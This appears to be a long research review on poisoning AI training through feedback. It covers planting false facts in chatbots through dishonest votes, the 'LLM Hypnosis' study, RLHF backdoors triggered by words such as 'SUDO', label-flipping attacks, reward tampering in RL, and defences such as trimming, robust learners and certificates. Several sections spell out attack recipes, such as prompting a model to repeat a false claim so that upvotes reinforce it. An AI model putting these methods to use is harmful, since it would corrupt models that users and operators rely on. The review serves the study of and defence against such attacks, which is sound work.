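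Cursor (2026) announced on 14 August that SpaceX had completed its acquisition of the company. In July, Moon (2026) had reported in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* that Grok 4.5 was the first model SpaceXAI trained with Cursor. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) describes using models to filter out problematic training examples, but another model wrote those examples, so this does not filter user feedback. SpaceXAI mentions no live loop. On 30 November, Cursor's product became Grok Build, according to Bonifacic (2026) in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*. It is unclear whether Composer's loop still runs, or whether a Grok model now learns in the same way.

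Other makers of coding tools use customer data more cautiously, or at least describe a slower process. Cognition, which makes the Windsurf editor, writes that feedback from production drives its training runs, with a reward designed as a proxy for a measure of user behaviour. This could mean engineers study the feedback and then start a new run. JetBrains may train on edit histories, prompts and responses from users who share them, and Zed does not train on customer data unless the customer opts in, but neither company describes live RL.

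RLinf's imitation of the Tab loop came closest, but it had too few real users to learn from, so the team used another language model to score the suggestions. A small coding model improved from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10 after training on about 3,000 examples, which suggests that the method can work with one reaction per request. But a single model scored every suggestion by the same standard, so the experiment didn't test what happens when some users give dishonest reactions.

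## Planting false facts through upvotes and downvotes

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) tests whether one ordinary user, by voting dishonestly, can teach a chatbot a falsehood that it then repeats to other people. RLinf's experiment did not include a dishonest voter. The researchers, at MIT and IBM, first posted the study in July 2025 and have since revised it.

The attacker can type prompts, read the answers and click thumbs up or thumbs down, but cannot write the model's answers or see the training data. The attack works only if the operator trains on those votes, as OpenAI did for the GPT-4o update.

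Voting seems to give an attacker too little access to plant a new fact. As with Composer, votes can only reward or penalize what the model writes, and a model is unlikely to write a claim unprompted if the claim never appeared in its training data. Many researchers had also described preference training as shallow, changing a model's tone and style but not its knowledge.

### Getting the model to write the false claim

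The attacker gets around the first problem by putting the claim in the prompt. The attacker gives the model a false statement and a harmless one, and asks it to pick one at random and repeat it. The attacker then upvotes the false statement when it appears and downvotes the other. In a stronger version, the prompt ends with a question that other users might ask, such as what a "wag" is (a jungle animal invented for the study), so that the model learns to associate the false answer with that question.

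Models comply with this fairly often. In a 2026 workshop poster on the revised study, Hilel, Bhagwat and colleagues report that the false statement appeared 68% of the time with Zephyr-7B (the small open model they attacked), 47% with Qwen 2.5 and 43% with GPT-5.

The attacker asks for a random choice because votes on an answer that the model always gives teach it almost nothing. The main experiments used KTO, which can learn from single votes. For an upvoted answer y to a prompt x, the KTO loss is

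1 − σ(β[log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) − z₀])

Here π(y|x) is the probability the model in training gives the answer, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability from a frozen copy of the original model. The function σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^−u) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant β sets the balance between following the votes and staying close to the frozen copy, and z₀ measures how far the model has drifted from that copy. A downvote reverses the sign of everything inside σ. Training lowers the loss, so an upvote raises the ratio of the two probabilities.

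An answer with a probability of 0.99 can become at most about 1.01 times as likely, while one that starts at 0.5 can double. A very rare answer has even more room to rise, but the attacker would hardly ever see it and be able to upvote it.

In a simplified case, the model chooses between two answers and gives the false one with probability p. The attacker can upvote the false answer only when the model gives it, which happens in a share p of attempts. Each upvote pushes the model towards that answer by an amount proportional to 1 − p, so the average push per attempt is proportional to p(1 − p). This is largest when p is 0.5 and about 25 times smaller when p is 0.01 or 0.99. The same formula applies to downvotes on the harmless answer.

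DPO has a similar requirement. Its loss compares the log-ratio of a preferred answer with that of a rejected one, so the operator needs one of each for the same prompt. If the model writes two answers independently, they differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 50% at p = 0.5 but only about 2% at p = 0.99.

### What the votes changed

Hilel and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B-beta, a 7-billion-parameter language model, on 2,000 examples. In the basic set-up, 10% of the examples were poisoned and the rest came from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset that stood in for honest users. After training, they gave the model a multiple-choice test on which statement about a subject was correct. They counted the attack as successful on a question if the model gave the false statement a higher probability than the harmless one.

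The researchers first measured an upper bound by letting the attacker write both prompts and answers directly into the training data. After training, the model chose the planted claims in 97% of the multiple-choice questions. Its score on TinyMMLU, a short test of general knowledge, fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%. Preference training can therefore teach a model false facts, and an operator who checks only general knowledge would not notice.

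The table gives the multiple-choice results for this attacker and for the ordinary user.

| Planted content | Training data | Success without the attack | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animals, direct access to data | 2,000 examples, 10% poisoned | 5% | 97% |
| Invented animals, votes only | 2,000 examples, 10% poisoned | 5% | 51% |
| Invented animals, votes only, target question added to the prompt | 2,000 examples, 10% poisoned | 5% | 65% |
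| False financial news, votes only | 1,000 poisoned and 2,000 ordinary examples | 27% | 85% |
| False financial news, votes only | 1,000 poisoned and 10,000 ordinary examples | 32% | 73% |
| Insecure code, votes only | 5,000 examples, 40% poisoned | 0–3% | 53% |

The false news consisted of four headlines, including a 9% one-day fall in the S&P 500 and an emergency interest-rate rise by the Federal Reserve. Hilel and colleagues varied the number of poisoned examples from 0 to 1,000 and trained 240 models for each combination of poisoned and ordinary data. The success rate generally reached 75% to 87% with 250 or more poisoned examples. However, the model already preferred the false headline about a third of the time before any attack. The researchers attributed this to a small model's tendency to make things up.

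The insecure code turned off the check that a program is really talking to the intended server, in this case the cryptocurrency exchange Binance's, so an eavesdropper could intercept and alter the traffic. Hilel and colleagues conclude that a few hundred poisoned votes are enough to produce such code, but the run that reached 53% used 2,000, or 40% of the training data. One hostile user is unlikely to supply anywhere near that share, so the code result is weaker evidence than the other two.

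The revised version of *LLM Hypnosis* repeats the baseline experiments with DPO, using the same model, data and poisoning rates. According to the abstract, the effects persist under both KTO and DPO, so they are not specific to KTO's loss.

The multiple-choice test may somewhat overstate how well the attack works. The study's configuration files list the same invented facts for training and evaluation, so some questions may test only whether the model recognises a sentence that received upvotes in training.

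### Preferring a false answer and volunteering it

The votes-only attack did much worse when the model answered open questions, which are what chatbot users usually ask, than when it chose between two statements. According to the poster, the attack succeeded in 11% of open answers about the invented entities and 8% of those about financial news, even with large amounts of training data. GPT-4o checked these answers for both the planted claim and subtler signs of its influence.

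The difference arises because a multiple-choice test compares only two of the many answers the model could write. Suppose that before the attack the model gives the false sentence a probability of 1%, the harmless one 2%, and all other answers 97%. If training swaps the first two probabilities, the attack goes from failing to succeeding on the multiple-choice test, but the model still writes the false sentence only 2% of the time when answering freely.

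In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) measured the same gap with an attacker who supplies ready-made preference pairs. They trained two models with DPO, using data with 10% poisoned pairs meant to make the models speak badly of AI whenever the subject came up. After training, both models gave the poisoned answer a higher probability than the alternative in about 99% of the poisoned training pairs. On new prompts about AI, however, one model wrote negative answers 30% of the time and the other 7%, both up from 1%.

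Preference training can have a stronger effect on what a model writes. In *DPOison-VL* (2026), the attacker poisoned 8% of the preference pairs for a small model that answers questions about images. On one of three tasks, the poisoned model wrote the attacker's answer about 80% of the time, by both automatic and human judgement. Part of the difference may be that this attacker had access to the training data, while an ordinary voter can't choose the wording of the answers or how they are paired.

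### From a laboratory model to a commercial chatbot

Hilel and colleagues trained one small model and planted two invented entities, four headlines and one security flaw. GPT-5 repeated the false statement 43% of the time when asked to choose, but nobody outside OpenAI can train it on the resulting votes to see whether they change it. A larger model's knowledge may also be harder to change than that of the small model, which got a third of the headlines wrong even before the attack.

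The simulated honest users are a bigger limitation. Zephyr had already been trained on UltraFeedback, and the researchers chose that dataset for the honest votes because more of it should barely change the model. The honest votes therefore didn't push the model in a new direction or contradict the planted claims. On a real service, honest users could downvote a false answer about interest rates, but few would see one about an invented animal, a new product or a small company.

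Commercial operators such as OpenAI also combine votes with other rewards, whereas Zephyr learned from votes alone. A separate reward for accuracy would discourage a model from repeating a false headline, but it may not cover subjects for which the operator has no reference answer. Hilel and colleagues acknowledge that operators may already filter out malicious votes, and say they contacted the major providers.

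### Attackers who rate answers or edit the dataset

A paid rater can have more influence than a chatbot user, because raters' comparisons train the reward model that later scores the language model's answers. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) studied a rater who writes harmful requests, adds a secret trigger word to each and marks the more harmful of two answers as better. The rater wants the finished model to obey any harmful request containing that word, which is called a backdoor. The researchers simulated this attack by altering a public Anthropic dataset and training Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

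The reward model was easy to corrupt. Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons (212 examples) cut its accuracy at recognising the safer answer from 75% to 44% when the trigger was present. Its accuracy on ordinary requests held up even when 10% of the comparisons were poisoned, so a routine check would have missed the poisoning.

To carry the backdoor over into the language model, the attacker had to poison about 5% of the comparisons, or roughly 2,100. The attacker no longer rates anything during the RL stage, so the backdoor grows only if the model writes harmful answers to prompts with the trigger often enough for the reward to reinforce them. The 5% figure assumes that the operator reuses the raters' prompts in this stage. Fewer poisoned examples sufficed when training ran for longer or the attacker stuck to one harmful topic. The researchers call the rates needed to survive RL "likely impractical"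 in an online summary of *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*. The MIT attack avoids this obstacle because KTO trains the language model directly on the votes.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, objected that raters can usually only rank answers, not add words to prompts, so they changed just the rankings. They aimed to make the model write longer answers, which cost more because providers often charge by the token. Their method, RankPoison, finds pairs in which the rater preferred the shorter answer. It keeps the pairs whose two answers get similar safety scores from a clean reward model, then flips the rankings where the answers differ most in length.

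With 5% of the labels flipped in this way, the trained model gave a longer answer than a clean model on 73.10% of prompts. Flipping labels on randomly chosen pairs of the same kind achieved only 57.09% and did more damage to the model's safety. But a single rater could not select flips this way, because RankPoison needs the whole dataset and a clean reward model. It suits a dataset supplier or an intruder better than the dishonest annotator Wang and colleagues describe.

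*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) analyses mathematically how few comparisons an attacker needs to add to bring the trained policy close to a chosen target. It assumes the attacker knows the whole learning problem and can write pairs of answers that differ in exactly the desired way. The required number depends on how much data the operator already has and, for DPO, on the parameters of the target and starting policies. The further the target is from the starting policy, the more DPO tends to stay near its starting point under attack, compared with RLHF (the classic method, which uses a reward model). If this carries over to large language models, DPO would resist a wholesale change of behaviour more than a small one, such as a single false fact.

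### Honest votes, filters and account limits

In the news experiment, adding honest feedback only partly offset the hostile votes. With 2,000 honest examples, 1,000 poisoned examples raised the success rate by 58 percentage points. The increase was still 41 points with 10,000 honest examples, so five times as much honest feedback removed about 30% of the effect.

Part of the reason may be that Hilel and colleagues updated the model after every 33 examples. Each poisoned example therefore made up a thirty-third of its batch, however large the dataset was, and adding honest examples mostly added batches. An operator that averages 100,000 reactions into each update, as in the earlier example based on Cursor, would dilute each hostile vote far more. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about dilution in a system with very large batches.

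Filtering the prompts looks more promising, because the attacker's prompt has to contain the false claim. The operator could exclude votes on answers that mostly repeat text from the prompt, though this would also discard some honest votes, such as those on proofread text. An attacker could try to draw out the claim without stating it, but that is hard when the claim isn't in the model's existing training data.

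Filters that look for strange words are easier to evade. They might catch a trigger such as "SUDO", which Rando and Tramèr used, but Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) designed a backdoor in *GREAT* that responds to violent requests written in an angry tone. They generated more than 5,000 angry passages and trained on a representative selection so that the backdoor would also respond to wording that was not in the training data, which leaves an operator with no fixed phrase to search for.

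Rando and Tramèr mention another precaution, which is to have one person write the prompt and another rate the answers. An operator can't do this with ordinary chatbot votes because users rate answers to their own prompts. It could, however, ask independent raters to confirm a sample of upvoted answers before training on them. Those raters would have to check whether the claim is true. If they judged only whether the model had followed instructions, they would approve either answer to a prompt that asks the model to choose at random.

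Limits per account have the same weakness here as they would at Cursor, because the attacker can open more accounts. If each account could contribute five votes to a training round, the attacker would need only 50 accounts to cast 250 votes. But an operator who checks votes by subject would easily notice 50 accounts all voting on an animal nobody else has asked about.

### Training that tolerates flipped labels

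*Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, October 2026) describes a defense that doesn't depend on identifying the hostile votes. It calculates in advance how much damage each comparison could do if someone had flipped it, then removes the most dangerous ones, whether or not they were flipped.

The calculation assumes a log-linear policy. A fixed function ψ turns each prompt and answer into a list of numbers, and training adjusts only the weights, one for each number. The probability of an answer is proportional to e raised to the weighted sum. Flipping a pair's label changes its gradient, the push it gives the weights, by β times the difference between the two answers' lists. The size of this change, s, is the same whichever answer the label favours, so the operator can compute it correctly even from poisoned data. The method, Trim-K,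 removes the K pairs with the largest s and trains on the rest. A softer version keeps these pairs but reduces their influence on training.

If the attacker flips at most K labels out of N, the gradient on the trimmed, poisoned data differs from that of ordinary DPO on the full clean data by at most

B + K × s_(K+1) / (N − K)

B is the error from discarding K pairs, and s_(K+1) is the largest score among the remaining pairs. From this, Yang and colleagues derive a limit on how much the trained policy can differ from the clean one, however long training lasts. The limit covers any choice of K flips, but it requires the weights to stay within a bounded region and the operator to know an upper bound on the number of flips. The guarantee fails if the operator sets K too low, and setting it too high discards good data.

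The guarantee does not show that trimming is safer than doing nothing. In ordinary DPO, K flips can move the average gradient by at most the sum of the K largest scores divided by N. The general upper bound that Yang and colleagues give for B is at least that large, though the true value of B may be much smaller. They also say that the guarantee does not rank one method above another.

The case for trimming therefore rests on experiments. Yang and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels in a dataset of 160,000 comparisons and measured the divergence between the resulting policy and one trained on clean data, where 0 means no difference. When they flipped the labels of the most influential pairs, trimming reduced the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018. Against an attack designed to steer the model towards a target policy, trimming reduced it only from 0.1296 to 0.1176. In that comparison, the methods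 with and without trimming both included a penalty for moving far from the starting point.

With fewer flips, the defence could do more harm than good. That is discouraging for a public chatbot, where one user's votes would normally be far less than 1% of the total. Yang and colleagues have so far tested the method on only small nonlinear policies, in preliminary experiments, so its value for a full language model is still unknown.

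## Altering the rewards: what it costs an attacker and what a robust learner can guarantee

Trim-K, the defence against flipped preference labels, works only if the operator can estimate how many labels an attacker might flip. A learner faces much the same problem when an attacker alters its numerical rewards directly. This case is simple enough for theorists to calculate how much the attacker must change and how much a well-designed learner can still lose.

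The attacker wants the learner to learn a target policy. At each step the environment produces a reward r, which the attacker may replace with an altered reward r̂ before the learner receives it. The total cost C is the sum of |r − r̂| over all steps, and the horizon T is the number of rounds. A learner's regret is how much less total reward it has earned by round T than the best policy would have. A no-regret learner's average regret per round goes to zero as T grows. An attack has sublinear cost if C/T also goes to zero. In the long run, the attacker then changes almost nothing per round, while the learner follows the target policy almost all the time.

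### Two couriers

Suppose a shop's software assigns each order to courier A or courier B and then receives a customer satisfaction score between 0 and 1. The true average scores are 0.8 for A and 0.5 for B. B's owner wants B to get the work and has tampered with the program that reports the scores. The shop handles T = 1,000,000 orders.

The software uses UCB1, a standard no-regret algorithm. For each courier, UCB1 adds a bonus of √(2 ln t / n) to the average score so far, where t is the number of orders so far and n is the number that courier has handled, and it picks the courier with the higher total. The bonus gives a courier with few orders another chance. Over T orders, the courier who looks worse gets at most about 8 ln T / gap² orders plus a small constant, where the gap is the difference between the two apparent averages. Without an attack the gap is 0.3, so B gets at most about 1,200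 orders and the shop's regret is at most about 370.

The attacker lowers A's score after each of A's deliveries and never changes B's. If A's scores average 0.4 after the tampering, B leads by 0.1 and A still gets up to 11,000 orders. The attacker then lowers A's score by an average of 0.4 per order, or up to about 4,400 in total. If the attacker instead reduces all of A's scores to zero, A gets only about 440 orders. The average reduction per order rises to 0.8, but the total falls to about 350.

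| A's average after tampering | Gap in B's favour | Orders A still gets, at most | Average change per order | Total cost C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.05 | 44,200 | 0.35 | 15,500 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 11,100 | 0.4 | 4,400 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 1,200 | 0.6 | 740 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 440 | 0.8 | 350 |

Heavier tampering on each trial requires less total change to the rewards, because the attacker alters a reward only when the software tries A. Doubling the gap cuts the number of those trials to a quarter, while the change per trial less than doubles. In every row, B gets more than 95% of the orders and the shop's regret is between 287,000 and 300,000.

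The attack that requires the least tampering is also the easiest to notice, if the operator checks the right scores. If the shop phoned ten of A's customers and compared their answers with the recorded scores, it would notice a row of zeros at once, but it might mistake a drop from 0.8 to 0.45 for bad luck. A random sample of all orders would probably miss the altered scores, because there are only 440 of them in a million.

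Raising B's scores would be a much worse plan. Lifting B's average from 0.5 to 0.9 creates the same gap of 0.1 as lowering A's to 0.4, but the attacker then has to add 0.4 to the score of nearly every order for as long as the attack lasts, a total of about 396,000.

### Changing rewards or changing what happens next

The advantage of leaving rewards for the target behaviour unchanged extends well beyond this example. *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) studies an attacker who knows the environment but knows only that the learner's algorithm has sublinear regret. The attacker gives the learner feedback from a second MDP, in which the target policy beats every other policy by some margin. If the two MDPs agree wherever the learner follows the target policy, the attacker alters feedback only when the learner deviates, which becomes rare. In simulations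 with four states, attacks that also changed the rewards for the target behaviour forced the same behaviour, but the total amount of tampering kept growing in proportion to time.

The advice is different for an agent that plans from a complete description of the MDP, because the attacker edits that description only once. Here Rakhsha and colleagues found that attacks could succeed with much smaller changes when they altered the target's rewards too. With the couriers, lowering A and raising B by 0.2 each creates a gap of 0.1, while changing A alone would require lowering it by 0.4.

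The same study compared altered rewards with altered transitions. An attacker who can set the rewards freely can make any policy optimal, but one who controls only the next state sometimes cannot. If every state gives the same reward, for instance, changing where the learner goes makes no difference. The basic transition attack punishes unwanted actions by sending the learner to the state with the lowest expected future reward under the target policy. This works if the loss in future reward is greater than whatever the unwanted action earns immediately. In the four-state environment, reward attacks worked for every margin tested, up to 1, while transition attacks became impossible above 0.85.

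A simulator developer who controls only the next states is therefore more restricted than someone who can write rewards, though the example of the robot at the crossing showed that this control can be enough for an attack. When they attack a learner while it is still learning, both kinds of attacker see its current action before deciding what to change.

### Limits on each change, and attackers who watch the learner

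The courier attacker could change a score by any amount. In *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020) study an attacker who can change each reward by at most Δ. The learner uses Q-learning, which keeps a table of Q-values and, after each step, moves one entry towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the next state. The attacker sees the state, action, true reward, next state and the learner's whole Q-table before choosing each change.

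Changes to rewards accumulate over future steps, so adding Δ to every reward raises every Q-value by Δ/(1 − γ), which is 10Δ when γ = 0.9. Zhang and colleagues prove that no attack that changes each reward by at most Δ can keep a Q-value further than this from its true value. They use such calculations to derive thresholds for Δ. Let g be the largest gap between the true Q-values of the best action and the target action in any state the attacker cares about. The attacker cannot keep the target policy in place if Δ is below (1 − γ)g/2, but if Δ is above (1 + γ)g/2, an attack exists that succeeds in all but a finite number of rounds. The learner eventually finds the correct policy in every state, despite the attack, if Δ is below another threshold, which depends on the smallest gap between the Q-values of the best and second-best actions in any state.

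Each courier order is a separate problem, so γ = 0 and the safe and unsafe thresholds are both 0.15. An attacker who can lower A's scores and raise B's by slightly more than 0.15 each can push A's average below 0.65 and B's above it. When γ = 0.9, the unsafe threshold is 19 times the safe one, and the theory does not determine what happens between them.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on a chain of five states with a goal at the right end, where the attacker wanted the learner to walk into the wall at the left end. The safe threshold for Δ was 0.0069 and the unsafe threshold was 0.132. Some attacks still worked at Δ = 0.1, so keeping Δ below the unsafe threshold does not guarantee safety.

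The chain also shows what an attacker gains by watching the learner. A fixed attack changes the reward for each action by the same rule throughout. To teach the learner what to do at the left-hand end, it has to wait for random exploration to take the learner there, and this wait can grow exponentially with the number of states. An adaptive attack reads the Q-table and first rewards moves that lead towards the left-hand end. With Δ = 0.2, a fixed attack left the learner off target for 9,430 of 100,000 steps. With Δ = 1, an adaptive attack needed about 30 steps, and a version that the researchers improved with RL needed 13. (Zhang and colleagues call this number of steps the attack's cost, but it does not measure how much reward the attacker changed.)

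The speed comes from large changes to the rewards, and at Δ = 0.1 the adaptive attacks did no better than the fixed ones. An operator who can limit how far each reward moves therefore also removes much of the benefit of spying on the learner. As another defence, Zhang and colleagues suggest designing rewards so that good actions beat bad ones by a wide margin. Multiplying all the rewards by ten would widen the margin, but it helps only if the attacker's limit does not also grow tenfold.

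### When the learner's features get in the attacker's way

A learner that cannot keep a table of every state has to generalise across states, which can make an attack harder. In a linear MDP, each state-action pair has a list of numbers called features, and the expected reward and transition probabilities are weighted sums of these features. A neural network can supply the features, so the model is less restrictive than it sounds.

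Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, give a test for whether an attacker can force a given target policy on a linear MDP at sublinear cost. The attacker sees the state, the action and the true reward before changing anything. The test looks for altered reward weights that satisfy three conditions:

- In every state that the target policy visits, the target action's Q-value is at least ε higher than that of any other action.
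- The target action's reward in those states stays exactly as it was.
- The weights stay within a fixed size limit.

The attacker finds the largest possible ε by solving a convex program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves reliably. If the largest ε is positive, the attack is possible against any no-regret learner. Each departure from the target policy adds at least ε to the learner's regret, so the number of departures is at most the regret divided by ε. The attacker has to alter rewards only for those departures, as with the couriers. If the largest ε is zero or negative, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues call the MDP intrinsically robust.

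A small change to the courier example makes it robust. Suppose the software describes each courier by punctuality alone, which is 1 for A and 0.5 for B, and predicts the score as a weight times punctuality. The true weight is 0.8, so the averages are 0.8 for A and 0.4 for B. Keeping B's average at 0.4 requires a weight of 0.8, which also fixes A's predicted score at 0.8. The largest ε is therefore −0.4, so the attack fails the test.

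The attacker could still report zeros for A, but those zeros would lower the single weight that the software uses for both couriers, so B's predicted score would also fall. A looks twice as good as B whenever that weight is positive, and scores between 0 and 1 can never make it negative. If the software kept a separate weight for each courier, the attacker could lower A's without changing B's, and the original attack would work again.

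The protection therefore comes from the assumption that punctuality determines satisfaction. If that assumption is false, the shop will assign orders badly even without an attacker, so an operator can't reasonably choose features for security alone.

The term "intrinsically robust" also suggests a broader guarantee than the theorem gives. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues prove the robust half of the theorem for only one learner, LSVI-UCB, which fits Q-values by linear regression and adds a bonus for uncertainty. Their version shrinks its estimates towards zero by an amount that grows over time, and its regret is of order T^(3/4). The proof shows that some no-regret learner resists the attack, but leaves open whether every learner does. The theorem also covers only one target policy at a time, so an operator would have to repeat the test for every behaviour of concern.

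An attacker who does not know the environment has a harder job. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues give a two-stage attack that first steers the learner to collect data, then uses the data to design a lasting penalty for actions the attacker does not want. The attack cost is of order T^(3/4), or about 32,000 for a million episodes, ignoring constants, but this result depends on many assumptions about the learner and the data. If the attack's own test fails, the attacker learns only that this method did not work.

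### Does the test work outside theory?

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tried the test on standard RL benchmarks using CTRL, a method that trains neural networks to produce features in which an environment is approximately linear. The benchmarks included Half-Cheetah, where the attacker wanted a simulated robot to run backwards, and Pendulum, where the attacker wanted the pendulum held sideways instead of upright. For each environment, they collected 100 sets of features that the test classified as attackable and 100 that it classified as robust. They then attacked the learner for up to 20,000 episodes.

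In the attackable cases, the learner showed the attacker's chosen behaviour 97% to 100% of the time, and the total change to the rewards always grew more slowly over time, as the theory predicts. In the robust cases, the attack failed to produce the behaviour 88% to 93% of the time. The few successes there are consistent with the theorem, which allows such attacks to succeed but says they require a large total change to the rewards.

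These results support the test, but they are weaker evidence about the robots. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues obtained both labels from the same environment by retraining CTRL until it happened to produce the features they needed. The label "robust" therefore applies to one set of learned features, not to Half-Cheetah itself. They acknowledge that the guarantee may not hold for the original environment, although in their conclusion they call intrinsic robustness "a strong safeguard" in applied systems. The experiments also attacked linear learners, the kind the theory describes, so they don't show what would happen to a robot trained with an ordinary deep RL algorithm.

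Small errors can also change the label. When the test was rerun on artificial linear MDPs with noise added to the reward weights, clear cases kept their label at least 98% of the time. Among cases near the boundary, agreement fell from 98% without noise to 60% at the highest noise level. Noise in the transition probabilities never changed a label, but even a little noise in the features often did. This is a problem because the operator of a complex system has to estimate the features.

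### Learners that limit the damage

An operator who cannot rely on the environment can choose a learner that tolerates some tampering. *Corruption-Robust Exploration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2021) gives regret bounds for RL with altered rewards and transitions. Its learner does not need the amount of corruption, C, as an input, but the bound multiplies C by roughly √T. *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Dann and Zimmert, 2022) improves this to order √T + C for MDPs small enough to list in a table, again without needing C as an input. Even without an attacker, a learner generally cannot do much better than order √T, so under this bound tampering adds regret of at most order C.

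However, this C is larger than the one in the courier calculation. In these papers the attacker must prepare the changes for a round before seeing the learner's action, and C counts the prepared changes whether or not they take effect. B's owner would have to decide before each order that A's score will drop by 0.4 if A gets the order. Over a million orders, this gives C = 400,000. Ignoring constants, the bound is then 1,000 + 400,000, more than the 300,000 the shop could lose by always choosing B, so the guarantee is worthless against this attack. It is much better against a short intrusion. If B's owner controlled the scores for only 10,000 orders, C would be 4,000 and the bound about 5,000.

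When the attacker sees the action first and C counts only the changes actually made, no learner can achieve regret of √T + C unless it knows something about C. Suppose B's true average is 0.5 in two shops. In the first, A's true average is 0.4 and nobody tampers with the scores. In the second, A's true average is 0.8, but the attacker makes A's scores look exactly like those in the first. The learner receives the same data in both shops, so it behaves the same way. In the first shop, choosing A loses 0.1 per order, so a learner with regret of 1,000 can choose A at most 10,000 times. In the second shop, the attacker's changes therefore total at most 4,000, but the learner chooses B for at least 990,000 orders and loses at least 297,000, nearly 60 times what √T + C would allow.

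The software can limit the damage if it knows an upper bound on C. An attacker with a total budget of C can shift a courier's average score over n orders by at most C/n. The software can add C/n to UCB1's bonus so that it never dismisses a courier whose low scores could be the attacker's work. With C = 4,400, B gets at most about 36,000 orders and the shop loses about 11,000 instead of nearly 300,000. When there is no attack, the extra exploration could raise the shop's regret to about 5,900, compared with 370 for ordinary UCB1.

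*Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) proves bounds for single-state problems like this one when the attacker sees the action first. If the learner knows C, its extra regret grows in proportion to C. If it does not, one of the paper's bounds grows with C². For the courier attack, where C is 4,400, that bound is far more than the shop could lose. An operator can sometimes estimate C from the attacker's access, for example from how many scores pass through one supplier's software. Without such an estimate, these guarantees offer little protection against an attacker who sees each action first.

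Low regret, like high benign return, does not rule out a backdoor planted through altered rewards.

### Assuming that the reward table is already poisoned

In *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2023), the agent receives a complete reward table that someone may already have altered. It considers every true table that could have led to the one it sees, and picks the policy with the best worst-case return. The order of moves is fixed, because the attacker edits the table before the agent acts. The agent need not know C, but it must know the margin by which the attacker wanted the target policy to beat the others, or an upper limit on that margin. It also assumes that the attacker made the smallest change that achieved this margin.

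For the couriers, suppose the margin is 0.1. The smallest change, measured by the sum of squared differences, lowers A from 0.8 to 0.6 and raises B from 0.5 to 0.7. The agent sees a gap of exactly 0.1, which suggests tampering. If someone tampered with the table, the true values must be 0.6 + x and 0.7 − x for some unknown x. Choosing each courier half the time gives an average of 0.65 whatever x is, and no other policy has a better worst case. The shop gets 0.65 per order, which is less than A's 0.8 but more than the 0.5 that the attacker intended.

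This defence depends on the attacker changing the rewards no more than necessary. If B's owner makes the gap 0.5 and the agent expects an attacker to leave a gap of at most 0.1, the table looks genuine and the agent chooses B every time.

### Certificates

A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change a particular result. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) certifies policies learned from stored data. The operator divides the recorded runs into separate groups, trains one policy on each group and lets the policies vote on every action. One altered run can affect only one vote. If 35 of 50 policies choose "wait" and 15 choose "go", an attacker who alters nine runs can at most bring the vote to 26 against 24, so the decision stands. This holds even if the attacker can read the whole dataset and change the chosen runs in any way. The calculation gives the number of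 altered runs that each decision can survive, so the operator does not have to guess in advance how many an attacker will alter.

With stored records of a million courier orders, the shop could train 1,000 policies on 1,000 orders each. If all of them preferred A, A would still win the vote after an attacker altered 499 records, however large the changes. However, each policy would learn from only a thousandth of the data. That is enough to compare two couriers but may be too little to train a robot.

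Voting of this kind does not carry over easily to a system that learns while in use, because an altered reward changes the learner's next actions and therefore the data it collects. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) certifies some simpler online learners. The attacker sees everything the learner has done so far and chooses the most damaging example from an allowed set, but each example reaches the learner only with a fixed probability. The method treats the attacker as an RL agent whose state is the learner's current parameters and whose action is the next poisoned example. The certificate is an upper limit on the damage per step that any such attacker could do in the long run.

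The attack on the couriers' scores is much harder if the attacker can alter each score only with a fixed probability. If the attacker can replace a random 1% of A's scores with zeros, A's average falls only from 0.8 to 0.792. To bring it below B's 0.5, the attacker would have to replace more than 37.5% of them. The original attacker could pick which scores to alter, and needed to alter no more than about 1% of all scores, and only 0.044% in the heaviest attack. An operator should therefore ask whether an attacker controls a random share of the feedback, as a few hostile customers might, or the software that all of it passes through.

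Bose and colleagues applied their method to estimating averages, classifying images with linear models, and a linear reward model that scores a chatbot's answers for helpfulness and correctness. With 1% to 5% of the image data poisoned, the damage from three kinds of attack always stayed below the certified limit. Poor choices of learning rate and regularisation (a penalty that keeps the weights small) made the reward model much easier to corrupt, and the certificates showed this in advance. The operator has to assume a poisoning rate but not a total C. The work does not certify an RL policy, and extending it to deep networks is still an open problem.

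### Training against simulated attackers

When robustness can't be proved, an operator can train a learner on attacks. Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026) did this for in-context RL in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*. In this setting, a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, chooses each action by reading a record of its recent actions and rewards. Its weights stay fixed after deployment, but it learns about each new task from this record, so false rewards can mislead it.

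The transformer and a population of attackers were trained together on 200 tasks. The attackers learned to reduce the transformer's true reward, and the transformer learned to pick the best action despite the false rewards. Each attacker saw the action and the true reward before choosing a replacement reward, and could alter the rewards on 40% of steps on average. The transformer did not need to be given C, but its training assumed a particular kind of attacker and a budget.

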